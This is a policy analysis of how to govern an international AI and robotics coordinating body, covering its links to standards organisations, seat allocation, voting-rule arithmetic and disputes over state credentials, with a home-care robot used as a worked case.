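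The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on whether it would be binding. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported binding rules, according to *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026) in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single opponent could have blocked the proposal.

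Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. Governments will spend 2027 and 2028 preparing a text, and will settle its legal form only after they have written it. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The mandate does not commit governments to ban any type of weapon. The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that option was open. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

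The need for consensus affected procedure as well as wording. On the first day, Russia objected to the agenda and wanted the EU and other observers to speak only in one session at the end of the week. Al Bayan reports that procedural objections led the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. These objections also kept the conference from reviewing how well countries apply the existing convention, as Nakamitsu complained.

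A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee that decides by majority, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations. But the call is not binding, and its opponents include some of the countries most likely to build these weapons. Switzerland therefore considers it progress that the major military powers agreed to work on a common text at all. Some observers have suggested negotiating a treaty outside the convention instead. Governments did this with landmines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty.

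A coordinating body for civilian AI and robotics should keep its link to the treaty talks on autonomous weapons narrow. The Red Cross wants limits on where and for how long some of these weapons can operate, and an effective way to switch them off. Makers of delivery robots face similar technical problems, so the body could share civilian test methods and definitions. It would gain little from taking a position on the treaty, and it might lose members it needs for its other work.

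### Five kinds of link

| Link | What it offers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The standards organisation takes part in the coordinating body's decisions | The same companies have a say through several members |
| Liaison | Each side sees the other's drafts and can comment | Nobody has time to read them |
| Joint committee | Both sides write one text | Two sets of approvals slow the work down |
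| Shared register | Everyone can see who is working on what | Similar titles hide different work, and nobody has to act |
| Formal referral | The coordinating body asks a named organisation to take on a problem | A request turns into an order about technical content |

Membership suits standards organisations badly. If ISO, IEC, IEEE and an industry association each had a vote, a large company could influence all four while also holding a business seat of its own, and a cap on seats per company would not prevent this. ISO would also be voting on matters that its own national bodies had never discussed. Some founders have ruled out membership anyway. WAICO is supposed to help align technical standards, but it could not admit ISO or IEC even as observers because they are non-governmental. It could still sign a cooperation agreement with them.

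Organisations can influence international standards through liaison, which the ISO/IEC directives divide into three categories. An organisation in category A can attend meetings, send experts to working groups and propose new projects. Category B, which is only for intergovernmental organisations, gives access to documents and allows them to observe meetings. Category C is for work in a single working group. Liaison organisations cannot vote, but committees must respond to all their comments and treat them like comments from countries.

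A new coordinating body should ask for category A liaison status, which the European Commission, the OECD and the WTO already have with the AI committee. To qualify, it must be a non-profit legal entity with members from a broad region or the whole world, and it must have a way of reaching consensus on the comments it sends. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote must also approve. An informal network without legal status would not qualify, which is a reason to settle the body's legal form early. Liaison also takes staff. The AI committee alone has more than 85 liaisons, including those with other standards committees, and a secretariat of ten could follow few of its projects closely.

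A joint committee makes sense when two organisations must accept the same test. SC 42 is a joint committee of ISO and IEC. Where separate ISO and IEC committees share only a working group, each organisation votes on the draft. If the draft passes in one and fails in the other, and the committees cannot agree on what to do, each decides for itself how to proceed, so years of joint work can end in two standards. The coordinating body should not sit on a joint committee as an author, because it would later have to judge whether the resulting standard left a gap.

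ISO already has the beginnings of a shared register, since it circulates links to the new projects of ISO, IEC and the ITU. Its July 2026 list gives each project's title, committee and contact person (ISO, 2026). One entry is a proposed standard on an "ontology", or structured vocabulary, for software testing. The AI committee's 2025 plan includes a project with almost the same title, in a group that the AI committee shares with the committee behind the July proposal. The two entries may be one project under a new number or two overlapping projects, and an email to the contact person would probably settle which. A coordinating body could add IEEE, WP.29 and ICAO to the list and pay someone to make such enquiries.

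Formal referral is the strongest of the five links and the easiest to misuse. The European Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC came with deadlines, and in October 2025 the two organisations agreed to exceptional measures to speed up the work, which let them publish a standard after a successful enquiry vote without a separate final vote. This may have been justified, but it shows how a powerful body making a request can change how technical experts work. A coordinating body should describe the problem, name the organisation it thinks should act and ask for a public answer by a set date. It should leave the choice of test and the numerical limits to the experts, and accept a refusal that comes with reasons.

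For most organisations, liaison and a shared register are enough, with referral for specific gaps.

### A home-care robot

A robot might help an older woman out of bed, bring her pills and call her daughter if she falls. A learned model would interpret what the robot sees and hears, and the manufacturer would update it over the internet every month. At least six groups of experts could claim responsibility for some part of this robot.

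| Part of the robot | Who would claim it |
|---|---|
| Arms and wheels moving close to a person | The robotics committee, which wrote ISO 13482 on personal care robots |
| Any medical function | IEC's medical equipment committees, partly through their joint group with the robotics committee |
| Electrical safety in the home | IEC's household appliance committee |
| The fall alarm | ISO's committee on assistive products |
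| The learned model | The AI committee, SC 42 |
| Camera recordings | The information security and privacy committee, and national data-protection authorities |

WP.29, ICAO and the weapons talks do not cover the robot if it stays indoors and unarmed. The existing committees have already done a good deal of work. *ISO/TC 299*, from Latvia's standards body LVS, lists two guides to applying ISO 13482 and one on medical equipment with some autonomy. ISO's July 2026 list adds a proposal on assistive products for monitoring and emergency alerts, which might cover the fall alarm.

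The first problem is deciding whether the robot is a medical device. In the EU and the United States, this depends largely on the purpose its maker declares. A robot sold as a "companion" that happens to notice falls may avoid medical rules that would apply to the same hardware sold as a "fall detection system". Standards committees cannot fix this, because national regulators decide how to classify the robot. A coordinating body could publish how different countries classify the same robot and bring their regulators together.

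The monthly update is harder to deal with. Suppose a new version of the model recognises falls better but also makes the robot approach people faster. The maker tested the robot's movements with the old version. The AI committee's management standard calls for the maker to control such changes, but it does not set a safe speed for a robot beside a bed. Medical rules on changes apply only if the robot is a medical device. Each committee could reasonably believe that another one decides when the maker has to repeat the physical tests.

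The coordinating body would start by asking the robotics, AI and medical committees whether an existing text covers the question. If none does, it should go to the management boards of ISO and IEC, which are already responsible for assigning work that concerns several committees. Setting up a rival procedure would waste time. The robotics and AI committees do not yet have a joint working group, so the body could suggest that they form one, led by the robotics committee because the danger is physical.

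If the boards did nothing, a body with category A status could propose the project itself. The proposal would need support from two-thirds of the voting members, and the project would need experts from at least five countries. A full standard could then take three years, during which the robot would receive about 36 updates. A Technical Specification should be quicker, though it would still need a vote to start the project, drafting time and a final eight-week vote. Meanwhile, the coordinating body could ask national regulators whether they require new tests after an update that changes how a robot moves, and publish their answers.

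## Dividing seats and counting votes

A draft standard can pass in ISO even if a fifth of the voting countries oppose it. At the Geneva weapons talks, one government can stop a proposal that the other 127 accept. The founders of a coordinating body have to choose a rule between these two. They will probably also want a small council, because a meeting of 100 governments cannot supervise a secretariat from month to month.

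Allocating seats and setting voting rules are separate decisions, though founders often argue about them as if they were one. A seat lets a country see the council's papers and hear the arguments, while the voting rules determine who can stop a proposal. A country can have a guaranteed seat and no veto, or share a seat with ten others and still belong to a group that can block the budget.

### How the UN filled the Panel's 40 seats

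*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a first draft from March 2025 that gave the UN Panel a different structure, with two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers, also serving in a personal capacity.

Governments then argued about how much influence they should keep. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any such channel. Resolution 79/325 created a single group of experts with no advisory committee.

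An open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, about 65 for each seat. According to the UN, the selectors looked first for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, then balanced disciplines, regions, sexes and levels of development, and gave "due consideration" to government nominees. The resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation and bars UN employees from serving. The 21 men and 19 women selected come from all five of the UN's regions.

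The nationality limit spread the seats widely. China, Germany and the United States have two members each and 34 other countries have one, according to a list from IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute. The two countries with about 90% of the supercomputing power have a tenth of the seats. EU citizens hold ten seats, a quarter of the total, because the limit applies to each country separately. Similarly, the affiliation limit keeps a single company from placing three people on the Panel but does not limit an industry. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company.

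The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded one. *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (United Nations, 2026) reports 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The United States had not blocked the resolution that created both bodies the previous August. Founders should not assume that consensus means support, since a government that does not block a resolution may still oppose the first step to carry it out.

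Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, who he said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could only accept the whole list, reject it or abstain.

Voting on each name would have solved Ukraine's problem but created a worse one, because any majority could have removed a scientist whose findings it feared. A few removals would also have upset the balance between regions. It seems better to keep the single list but let governments challenge a candidate over conflicts of interest before the vote, in front of a committee that must publish the reasons for its decisions.

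### The dispute over the Panel's independence

In July 2026, a week after the Panel released its first report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected that nobody could tell how independent the Panel was. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) said in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that they had no evidence of capture. Dignum had also served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism did not come from people who wanted it to fail.

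They also complained that it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's reports, as they do with the IPCC's summaries. The UN says the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval, which partly answers this. Governments have more influence over who sits on the Panel, and all the members' terms end in February 2029. An expert who hopes for a second term has some reason not to annoy the people who grant it. Staggered terms, or a single longer term, would weaken that incentive.

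Tucker and colleagues make a stronger case on private interests. Panel members have to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could cause a conflict, but Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the report, which named its donors without giving amounts or conditions. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews declarations in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and have a standing committee that can make a member step aside.

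They also criticised the evidence. The report warns that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems, yet it relies heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them. The Panel could hardly have avoided this, because independent figures on the newest systems are scarce. But it could have marked which figures came from developers and explained how much weight it gave them.

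The report says that no member endorses every point in it, but readers can't tell which points the members disagreed about. Maria Ressa, one of the co-chairs, told reporters that their differences were evident and that they had found a shared language in the science, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Finding that shared language is an achievement for 40 people from 37 countries, but a minister deciding how much to spend on a risk would still want to know whether two members or 19 doubted it.

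Much of the trouble comes from the resolution, which contains no rules of procedure. A plenary of governments sets the rules at the IPCC, but the UN Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write their own. This protects them from governments but gives outsiders no standard to check them against. Britain's delegate asked in February for published rules on how the Panel writes reports, uses evidence and handles disagreement. Tucker and colleagues asked for much the same thing five months later.

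They also wanted a firm separation between the Panel and its secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates. That office has its own policy aims. Oweke reports that governments had been unwilling to give the office this role and preferred a wider group of UN agencies. Staff from the ITU and UNESCO take part, and the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Drafters can avoid this argument by naming the secretariat in the founding text and specifying who may give it instructions.

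### Reserved seats and a council of states

A body that reserves seats for independent experts must still decide which governments should supervise its budget and programme. The IAEA's statute reserves some of the 35 seats on its board for states with technical capability. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials. It also designates the most advanced member from any of eight regions not represented among the ten. In practice the board designates 13 states, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms.

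The IAEA's statute does not name the 13 designated states, so the list can change as countries' abilities change. The UN Charter, by contrast, names the five permanent members of the Security Council, and no amendment can take effect unless all five ratify it. The weakness of the IAEA's method is that the sitting board decides who counts as advanced, and most of the designated states are already members.

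A designated state has one vote, like any other board member. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia, which both have designated seats, voted against the resolution but could not stop it. If all 35 members vote, the 13 designated states can block a budget, which needs a two-thirds majority, but they cannot pass anything without votes from other members.

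An AI body could copy this, but it would have to define "most advanced". The United States and China lead by a long way in computing power, but the Netherlands would qualify on chip-making equipment, and Japan and Germany on industrial robots. Founders could reserve a few seats under each of several published measures and recalculate who qualifies every three years. The sitting board would then not make the decision, though there would be some disputes over statistics.

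Morse and colleagues, working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, wanted both governments and experts in the UN's structure. They proposed a council of 40 member states, which the Assembly would elect for three years. Each region would have three or four seats, the rest would be open, and by custom the leading AI countries would always have a place. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the yearly report. Current employees of governments or companies could not join the committee, nor could anyone with substantial consulting income from either. This rule would have excluded the four technology-company employees now on the Panel. Up to three people with industry ties could sit on each of four working groups.

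The council would approve the list of experts and the final report. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' wording would take two-thirds of the council. If all 40 states voted, a change would need 27 votes, so 14 states could protect a sentence the others disliked. The drawback is that 14 states could also withhold approval from the whole report.

A council of states should control the money and the programme, and the experts should publish their findings without a vote, with footnotes for any government that disagrees. Morse and colleagues argued that governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have helped to approve. They may be right, and the American vote in February showed how little protection a purely expert panel has when a large government turns against it. But approval is a poor way to win governments' support for a body whose main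 product is a list of gaps and overlaps, because some of those gaps will embarrass a member.

### Who can block a decision

The simplest way to compare voting rules is by the smallest number of members that can block a proposal. The table includes the rule in the *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Exporting and importing countries vote separately under this agreement. The table also includes the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which funds environmental projects in developing countries.

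| Rule | Example | What a proposal needs | Smallest group that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Talks on autonomous weapons | No formal objection from anyone present | One state |
| One state, one vote | Important questions in the World Health Organization (WHO) | Two-thirds of the votes for and against | Just over a third of the states voting |
| Weighted votes | Major decisions in the IMF | 85% of all votes | The United States |
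| Double majority by number and money | GEF | 60% of the countries, and countries that give 60% of the money | A few large donors, or just over 40% of the countries |
| Double majority by group | Global Fund | Two-thirds of each of two ten-seat groups | Four seats in either group |
| Double majority with weights | Cocoa agreement | Two-thirds of the exporters' votes and two-thirds of the importers' | Côte d'Ivoire or the EU |

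Consensus protects every member equally, so a powerful state risks little by joining. It also lets any member demand concessions in return for not objecting, as in the dispute over the word "negotiate" at the weapons talks. Because silence counts as agreement, a government must attend and object to block a decision. Small delegations that cannot attend every meeting therefore lose this protection in practice.

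If each state has one vote, Saint Kitts and Nevis, with about 50,000 people, has as much voting power as India. Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024), in *Voting rights in treaties*, found that treaties generally use this rule, though the details differ. The WHO ignores abstentions when it counts a majority. The convention of the International Maritime Organization requires two-thirds "of those present" for its most important decisions. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds, and of the 30 states attending, 16 vote for it, eight vote against and six abstain. By the WHO's method, it has 16 of 24 votes and passes. Read literally, the maritime wording gives it 16 of 30, and it fails.

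The main exception to one state, one vote is the EU, which often votes on behalf of its members. Schouten and colleagues point out that a single EU delegate can then cast up to 27 votes, even when some of those countries are absent. During talks on the WHO's pandemic agreement, EU negotiators threatened to walk out over a draft that would have counted votes only for parties that were accredited and present. The final text, quoted in the European Union's *Art. 25 Right to vote* (2025), keeps one vote for each party but allows a regional organisation to vote for its members on matters within its powers. In a body of 60 states that included the whole EU, the bloc alone could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

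Weighted voting gives more votes to members that contribute more or have more at stake. In the IMF, a small share of the votes is split equally among all members, and the rest depend on members' quotas, which broadly reflect the size of their economies. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, just enough to block decisions that need 85%. Weighting by computing power would be far more lopsided. The United States would have about 75% of the votes and could pass anything under a two-thirds rule without another member's support.

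Grouping countries into constituencies keeps a board small. The IMF's board has 25 directors for about 190 countries, and most directors represent a group. A director must cast all of the group's votes the same way, so the tally does not show when a country disagrees with its group. The GEF's council has 32 seats, but a representative can split the group's votes according to what each country wants. An AI body with shared seats should also allow split votes, because countries in the same region may disagree sharply about AI. Kazakhstan and its neighbours, for instance, do not all belong to Pax Silica.

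Under a double majority, neither of two groups can pass a decision without the other. The Global Fund groups donor governments with business and private foundations, and developing countries with civil society. A decision needs seven votes from each group when all ten of its members are present. The three civil society members can therefore block a decision with the support of just one developing country.

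The cocoa agreement shows how weights can undo this balance. Exporters share 1,000 votes and importers another 1,000. Each exporting country gets five votes plus a share of the rest in proportion to its exports over three years, up to 400 votes. Côte d'Ivoire, which accounts for about 46% of exports, reaches that limit. When a decision needs two-thirds of the exporters' votes, 400 votes are enough to block it, so Côte d'Ivoire has a veto. A limit of 333 would have removed the veto, at least when every exporter votes.

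On the other side, the EU is exempt from the limit and has 947 of the 1,000 votes. Russia and Switzerland have the remaining 53. The United States is the second-largest importer but does not belong to the organisation, so no other member can balance the EU. Members pay in proportion to their votes, so the EU pays about 47% of the budget.

Blocking a proposal takes some effort, because members try for consensus first. If they then vote and three or fewer countries on one side cause the proposal to fail, they vote again within 48 hours, which leaves time for persuasion. Côte d'Ivoire can also prevent a session from opening by staying away, but only for a day. From the second day, a quorum requires only a simple majority of each side's votes, and the other exporters have 600 votes. Since only votes cast count, they could then decide without Côte d'Ivoire. The EU can prevent a quorum indefinitely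 by staying away, because the importers never have one without it.

Founders should also check the amendment clause. Changing the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires approval from a majority of its parties, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board when the proposal circulates. A country with a two-year elected seat on that board can therefore veto a change to a separate treaty.

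### WAICO's rule with 3, 29 and 38 members

Each WAICO member has one vote in the Council, according to Anna Sytnik, a Russian policy specialist who described the published agreement in the newspaper *Kommersant*. Under Article 7, as Magliveras summarises it, at least two-thirds of all members must attend, and they first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

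With 29 members, two-thirds is 19.3, so 20 have to attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so if all 20 vote, a proposal needs 14 votes. Magliveras gives the number as 13, which is only 65% of 20. The table assumes nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends | Votes against that block (quorum only / everyone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 / 2 |
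| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 7 / 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 9 / 13 |

In a poorly attended meeting, then, 14 of 29 members or 18 of 38 could pass a decision, slightly less than half in both cases. Opponents can also stop a meeting by keeping ten of 29 members or 13 of 38 away, the same number they would need to defeat a proposal at a full meeting. They therefore gain nothing by staying away unless they doubt that their allies will vote with them.

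Abstentions lower the number of votes needed if WAICO treats them as the WHO does. With 20 members present and one abstaining, 13 votes would be enough, which matches Magliveras's figure. In principle, one vote could carry a decision if everyone else abstained.

He also warns that with three members, a decision could pass with only one in favour. This can happen only if two members attend and one abstains, because a vote against would leave one vote in favour out of two. Even then it would rarely matter, since a member willing to abstain would probably not have blocked consensus.

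The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China and Russia have already given their approval, so the Council could begin with only three members. Whichever country came third, those two could form a quorum without it and outvote it when it attended. An early Council could adopt rules of procedure and a scale of contributions before most of the 38 founding states had a vote. States that joined later could try to change these, but they would need a two-thirds majority.

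Members with equal votes may also have unequal roles in preparing decisions. Sytnik notes that the agreement does not require the chair to rotate between regions in a fixed order, and that there is no permanent independent body for scientific advice. A member with a large team near the secretariat in Shanghai will usually know more about a proposal than one with a part-time official on another continent.

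### Illustration: one proposal under three rules

This example uses an invented council with 30 seats, one for each member state. Two states are large suppliers of AI and robots, eight are smaller suppliers, and 20 mostly buy from the others. The member states are voting on whether to publish a yearly list of serious accidents that includes the makers' names.

Under the first rule, each state has one vote and the proposal needs two-thirds, or 20 votes. Under the second, the large suppliers have 20 votes each, the smaller suppliers five and the buyers one, for a total of 100. The proposal again needs two-thirds, or 67 votes. Under the third, it needs a majority of both groups, which means at least six of the ten suppliers and 11 of the 20 buyers.

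| Who supports the list | One state, one vote | Weighted votes | Double majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 buyers and no suppliers | 20: passes | 20: fails | 0 and 20: fails |
| All ten suppliers and no buyers | 10: fails | 80: passes | 10 and 0: fails |
| One large supplier, five smaller ones and 15 buyers | 21: passes | 60: fails | 6 and 15: passes |
| Both large suppliers, five smaller ones and 11 buyers | 18: fails | 76: passes | 7 and 11: passes |
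| Eight smaller suppliers and 20 buyers | 28: passes | 60: fails | 8 and 20: passes |

If each state has one vote, the buyers can publish the list even if every supplier objects. Weighted voting lets the suppliers decide everything without any buyer's support. The double majority prevents both outcomes but makes blocking easier, because five suppliers can stop a proposal that the other 25 states support. Blocking takes 11 states under one state, one vote, and 34 votes under weighted voting, which the two large suppliers have between them.

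In the last row, 28 of the 30 states want the list, and the proposal passes under two of the three rules. But if companies in the two large supplier countries hold the accident records, those governments may refuse to collect them, and the list will be mostly blank. Outvoting the main reporters achieves little when the task depends on voluntary reports. Under the weighted rule the proposal fails, so the other members at least learn of the problem before they hire anyone to compile the list.

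A double majority also depends on who assigns members to the groups. In the third row, six out of ten suppliers are in favour. If two of the buyers that voted against had registered as suppliers, six out of 12 suppliers would be in favour, which is not more than half, and the proposal would fail. The cocoa agreement lets some producing countries choose their group, which is manageable when trade statistics can show who exports beans. A country that buys foreign AI models and builds its own delivery robots could reasonably claim to belong to either group.

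### Matching the rule to the decision

A coordinating body at the lower end of the ladder does not need a double majority for its ordinary work, since its recommendations bind nobody. One vote per state, after a serious attempt at consensus, should be enough. Founders might keep a double majority for the budget, because states that contribute little could otherwise outvote the few large contributors on how to spend the money. If members later agreed to add certification or inspection, they would need to reconsider the voting rule too.

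The ordinary clause might read:

> Members shall try to decide by consensus. If a proposal fails at two meetings in a row, any member may call a vote. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the members voting for or against it, and more than half of all members, are in favour. Until 15 states have joined, members may decide only by consensus. A regional organisation may vote only on behalf of those of its members that are present. The yearly comparison of programmes does not need a vote, but any member may attach a statement of disagreement.

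With 38 members, this would raise the minimum from 18 votes to 20, regardless of how many members were absent or abstained. It would also protect the third country to join from the first two. The EU would probably resist the sentence on regional organisations, as it did in the pandemic talks. Founders who need access to the EU's market could drop that sentence, but they should first work out what share of the votes 27 would be in a council of the size they expect.

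## Deciding who speaks for a state whose government is disputed or absent

A rule of one vote per state works only if everyone knows who may cast each vote. They usually do, but a government can fall or split while the state remains in every organisation it has joined, with the same treaty obligations and unpaid dues. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Marks 80 Years of UN Membership* (2026) notes that Afghanistan's dispute at the UN is about credentials, the documents that name a government's delegates, and not about its membership. Founders therefore need to settle who may act for such a state, but can leave its membership unchanged.

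The same principle applies to a state's liability. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2016 and 2017, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026). The judgment binds the state, so a future government made up of the generals' opponents would inherit it.

Recognition is one government's acceptance that another is the lawful government of its country. Many governments avoid the question and deal with whoever is in charge. Gunness and Lilly (2021) point out in *United Nations Credentials Committee* that an international organisation cannot do this, because it has to know whose delegate to let in. Their legal opinion comes from a group that campaigns against Myanmar's military, though the opinion's account of earlier disputes relies mostly on UN documents.

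A founding text has to cope with three situations:

- Two governments claim the same state, as in Myanmar. Both can send a delegate, so the body has to pick one or turn both away.
- A de facto authority runs the country but few others recognise it, as with the Taliban in Afghanistan. The person in the seat may then have no control over anything at home.
- No government works at all, as in Somalia after 1991, and nobody can send a delegate with real authority.

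### How the UN checks credentials

The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* set out most of the steps, and custom supplies the rest.

1. The head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister signs a document naming the delegates. The state sends it to the Secretary-General, if possible a week before the session opens.
2. The General Assembly appoints a Credentials Committee of nine countries for the session. China, Russia and the United States customarily have seats, and the other six change.
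3. Any member state may object to a delegate. That delegate still sits provisionally, with full rights, until the Committee has reported and the Assembly has decided.
4. The Committee examines the documents. Normally it checks only that the right official issued them, but when two rival sets arrive it has to consider which authority could issue them.
5. The Assembly votes on the Committee's report or, more often, approves it without a vote.

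The UN is lenient about delegates' paperwork unless there is a dispute. When the Credentials Committee met in 2024, only 84 states had sent formal credentials, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024). Another 106 had sent a copy, a letter or a diplomatic note, and Sierra Leone had sent nothing. The Committee accepted the delegates of all 190 states that had sent something, on the understanding that any missing formal credentials would follow. It met only once, ten weeks after the session opened, by which time delegates had already been at work for most of the autumn.

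Myanmar and Afghanistan, the last two of the UN's 193 members to be considered, each had two sets of delegates. The Committee postponed both cases and said it would return to them later in the session. It had used much the same wording in 2022, which left the sitting envoys in place, according to the Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022).

Deferring a decision on credentials favours whoever already has the seat. In Myanmar's case, that is the envoy of an ousted elected government. In Hungary's case, after 1956, it was the government that Soviet-led troops had installed. Its delegates took part provisionally until 1963, while the Assembly took no decision on their credentials. The Committee can also leave the seat empty when it defers, as it did for Cambodia in 1997.

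### The criteria that governments removed in 1950

The Assembly once came close to adopting a list of criteria. In 1950 the Communists controlled mainland China, while the Nationalists in Taiwan still held China's UN seat. UNESCO had asked the UN for general criteria so that agencies would not reach different answers.

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Political Committee* (1950) describes the proposals. Britain wanted to seat any government that controlled "all or nearly all" of the territory and had the obedience of most of the people, if this looked permanent. Cuba's list included the general consent of the population and respect for human rights. Nationalist China wanted free elections and no help from foreign aggressors, which would have excluded its rival. A group of 14 countries then reduced the proposals to three factors:

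- whether the new authority controlled the territory and the population generally accepted it;
- whether it was willing to carry out the state's duties under the UN Charter;
- how far it had come to power through processes inside the country.

Egypt moved to delete all three, and the committee agreed by 27 votes to 13, with 14 abstentions. Britain, India, the Soviet Union, Afghanistan and Burma (now Myanmar) voted for deletion. The United States voted to keep the list.

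The remaining text became resolution 396 (V), the UN General Assembly's *Recognition by the United Nations of the Representation of a Member State* (1950). It recommends that the Assembly consider rival claims in light of the Charter's purposes and principles and "the circumstances of each case". It also recommends that other UN bodies and the specialised agencies take the Assembly's "attitude" into account. The draft had used the word "decision", but Belgium persuaded the committee to weaken it. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 36 votes to six, with nine abstentions.

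This is still the main guidance, and precedents since then support almost any answer. Gunness and Lilly found that control of the country usually mattered most until 1990. From 1991 to 1993 the Assembly accepted the delegates of Haiti's elected president while the generals who had overthrown him ran the country. It also kept accepting delegates from Liberia's ousted government for years after rebels killed the president, because no other Liberian group applied.

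### Myanmar, Afghanistan, Sudan, Libya and Somalia

Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government appointed Myanmar's UN ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun. On 26 February 2021, weeks after the coup, he asked the UN General Assembly for the strongest possible action against the military, which dismissed him the next day. He has kept the seat since and works with the National Unity Government (NUG), which the coup's opponents formed. He made 76 statements at UN meetings during the session that opened in 2024, according to Mizzima's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative* (2025).

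The generals tried again in September 2026. Their leader, Min Aung Hlaing, had retired from the army and become civilian president in April. The foreign ministry in Naypyidaw called the status of the ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, a "temporary arrangement" that rested on yearly deferrals, according to Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*. It nominated a former colonel to replace him. The UN deferred the question again on 2 December, as reported in DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (2026). In a statement published by Burma Campaign UK, 191 organisations called this a rejection of Min Aung Hlaing. The ministry's description is more accurate legally, since the UN has approved neither side. But the groups are right that Kyaw Moe Tun will still speak for Myanmar next year.

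Afghanistan shows that a UN seat can give a state little voice. Only Russia recognises the Taliban, according to VOA's *Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country’s seat*. Naseer Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat of the fallen republic, has led Afghanistan's UN mission in New York since December 2021. But the country has not spoken in the General Assembly's main annual debate for six years. This September Faiq missed his slot because he was at another UN event, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*.

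Faiq may not be able to vote either. A state that owes two full years of dues loses its vote unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. By October 2025, Afghanistan had failed to get this exemption two years in a row, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries*. Faiq's mission has no tax revenue, and the Taliban have little reason to pay for an opponent's seat. Even so, the Assembly elected Afghanistan as a vice-president in June 2026, according to Shorouk News' *انتخاب أفغانستان نائبا لرئيس الدورة الـ81 للجمعية العامة للأمم المتحدة*.

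In Sudan, the army seized full power in October 2021. In April 2023 it went to war with the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that announced its own government in 2025. The UN has continued to deal with the army's side, and the Credentials Committee accepted Sudan's delegates in 2024 without recording any rival claim. The African Union suspended Sudan after the 2021 coup, so the same authorities could represent the country at the UN but not take part in the African Union.

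In 2011, the Assembly voted 114 to 17 to seat the Libyan rebels' council before the war had ended. Rival administrations have divided the country for most of the time since 2014. The Committee deferred a decision on competing claims to Libya's seat in 2022. It accepted Libya's delegates in 2024, when the country still had two administrations, so acceptance by the UN is poor evidence that a dispute is over.

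After Somalia's government collapsed in January 1991, the country remained a UN member, though its seat in the General Assembly was empty for most of the decade. In 1992 a judge in London refused to let a self-declared interim government collect the proceeds of a cargo of rice that the old government had bought, because the interim government did not control enough of Somalia. In 2000 the UN seated a transitional government that controlled only part of the capital. Somalia has since returned to diplomacy, and in late 2026 it was finishing a two-year term on the UN Security Council.

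### One country, several answers

Organisations have not agreed about Myanmar, even within the UN system.

| Organisation | Who represented Myanmar |
|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, since 2021 | The envoy of the ousted elected government |
| ILO conference, 2021 | No government delegation |
| International Court of Justice, from 2022 | A team sent by the military government |
| ASEAN summits, from October 2021 | Nobody at first, then a senior civil servant from 2024 |
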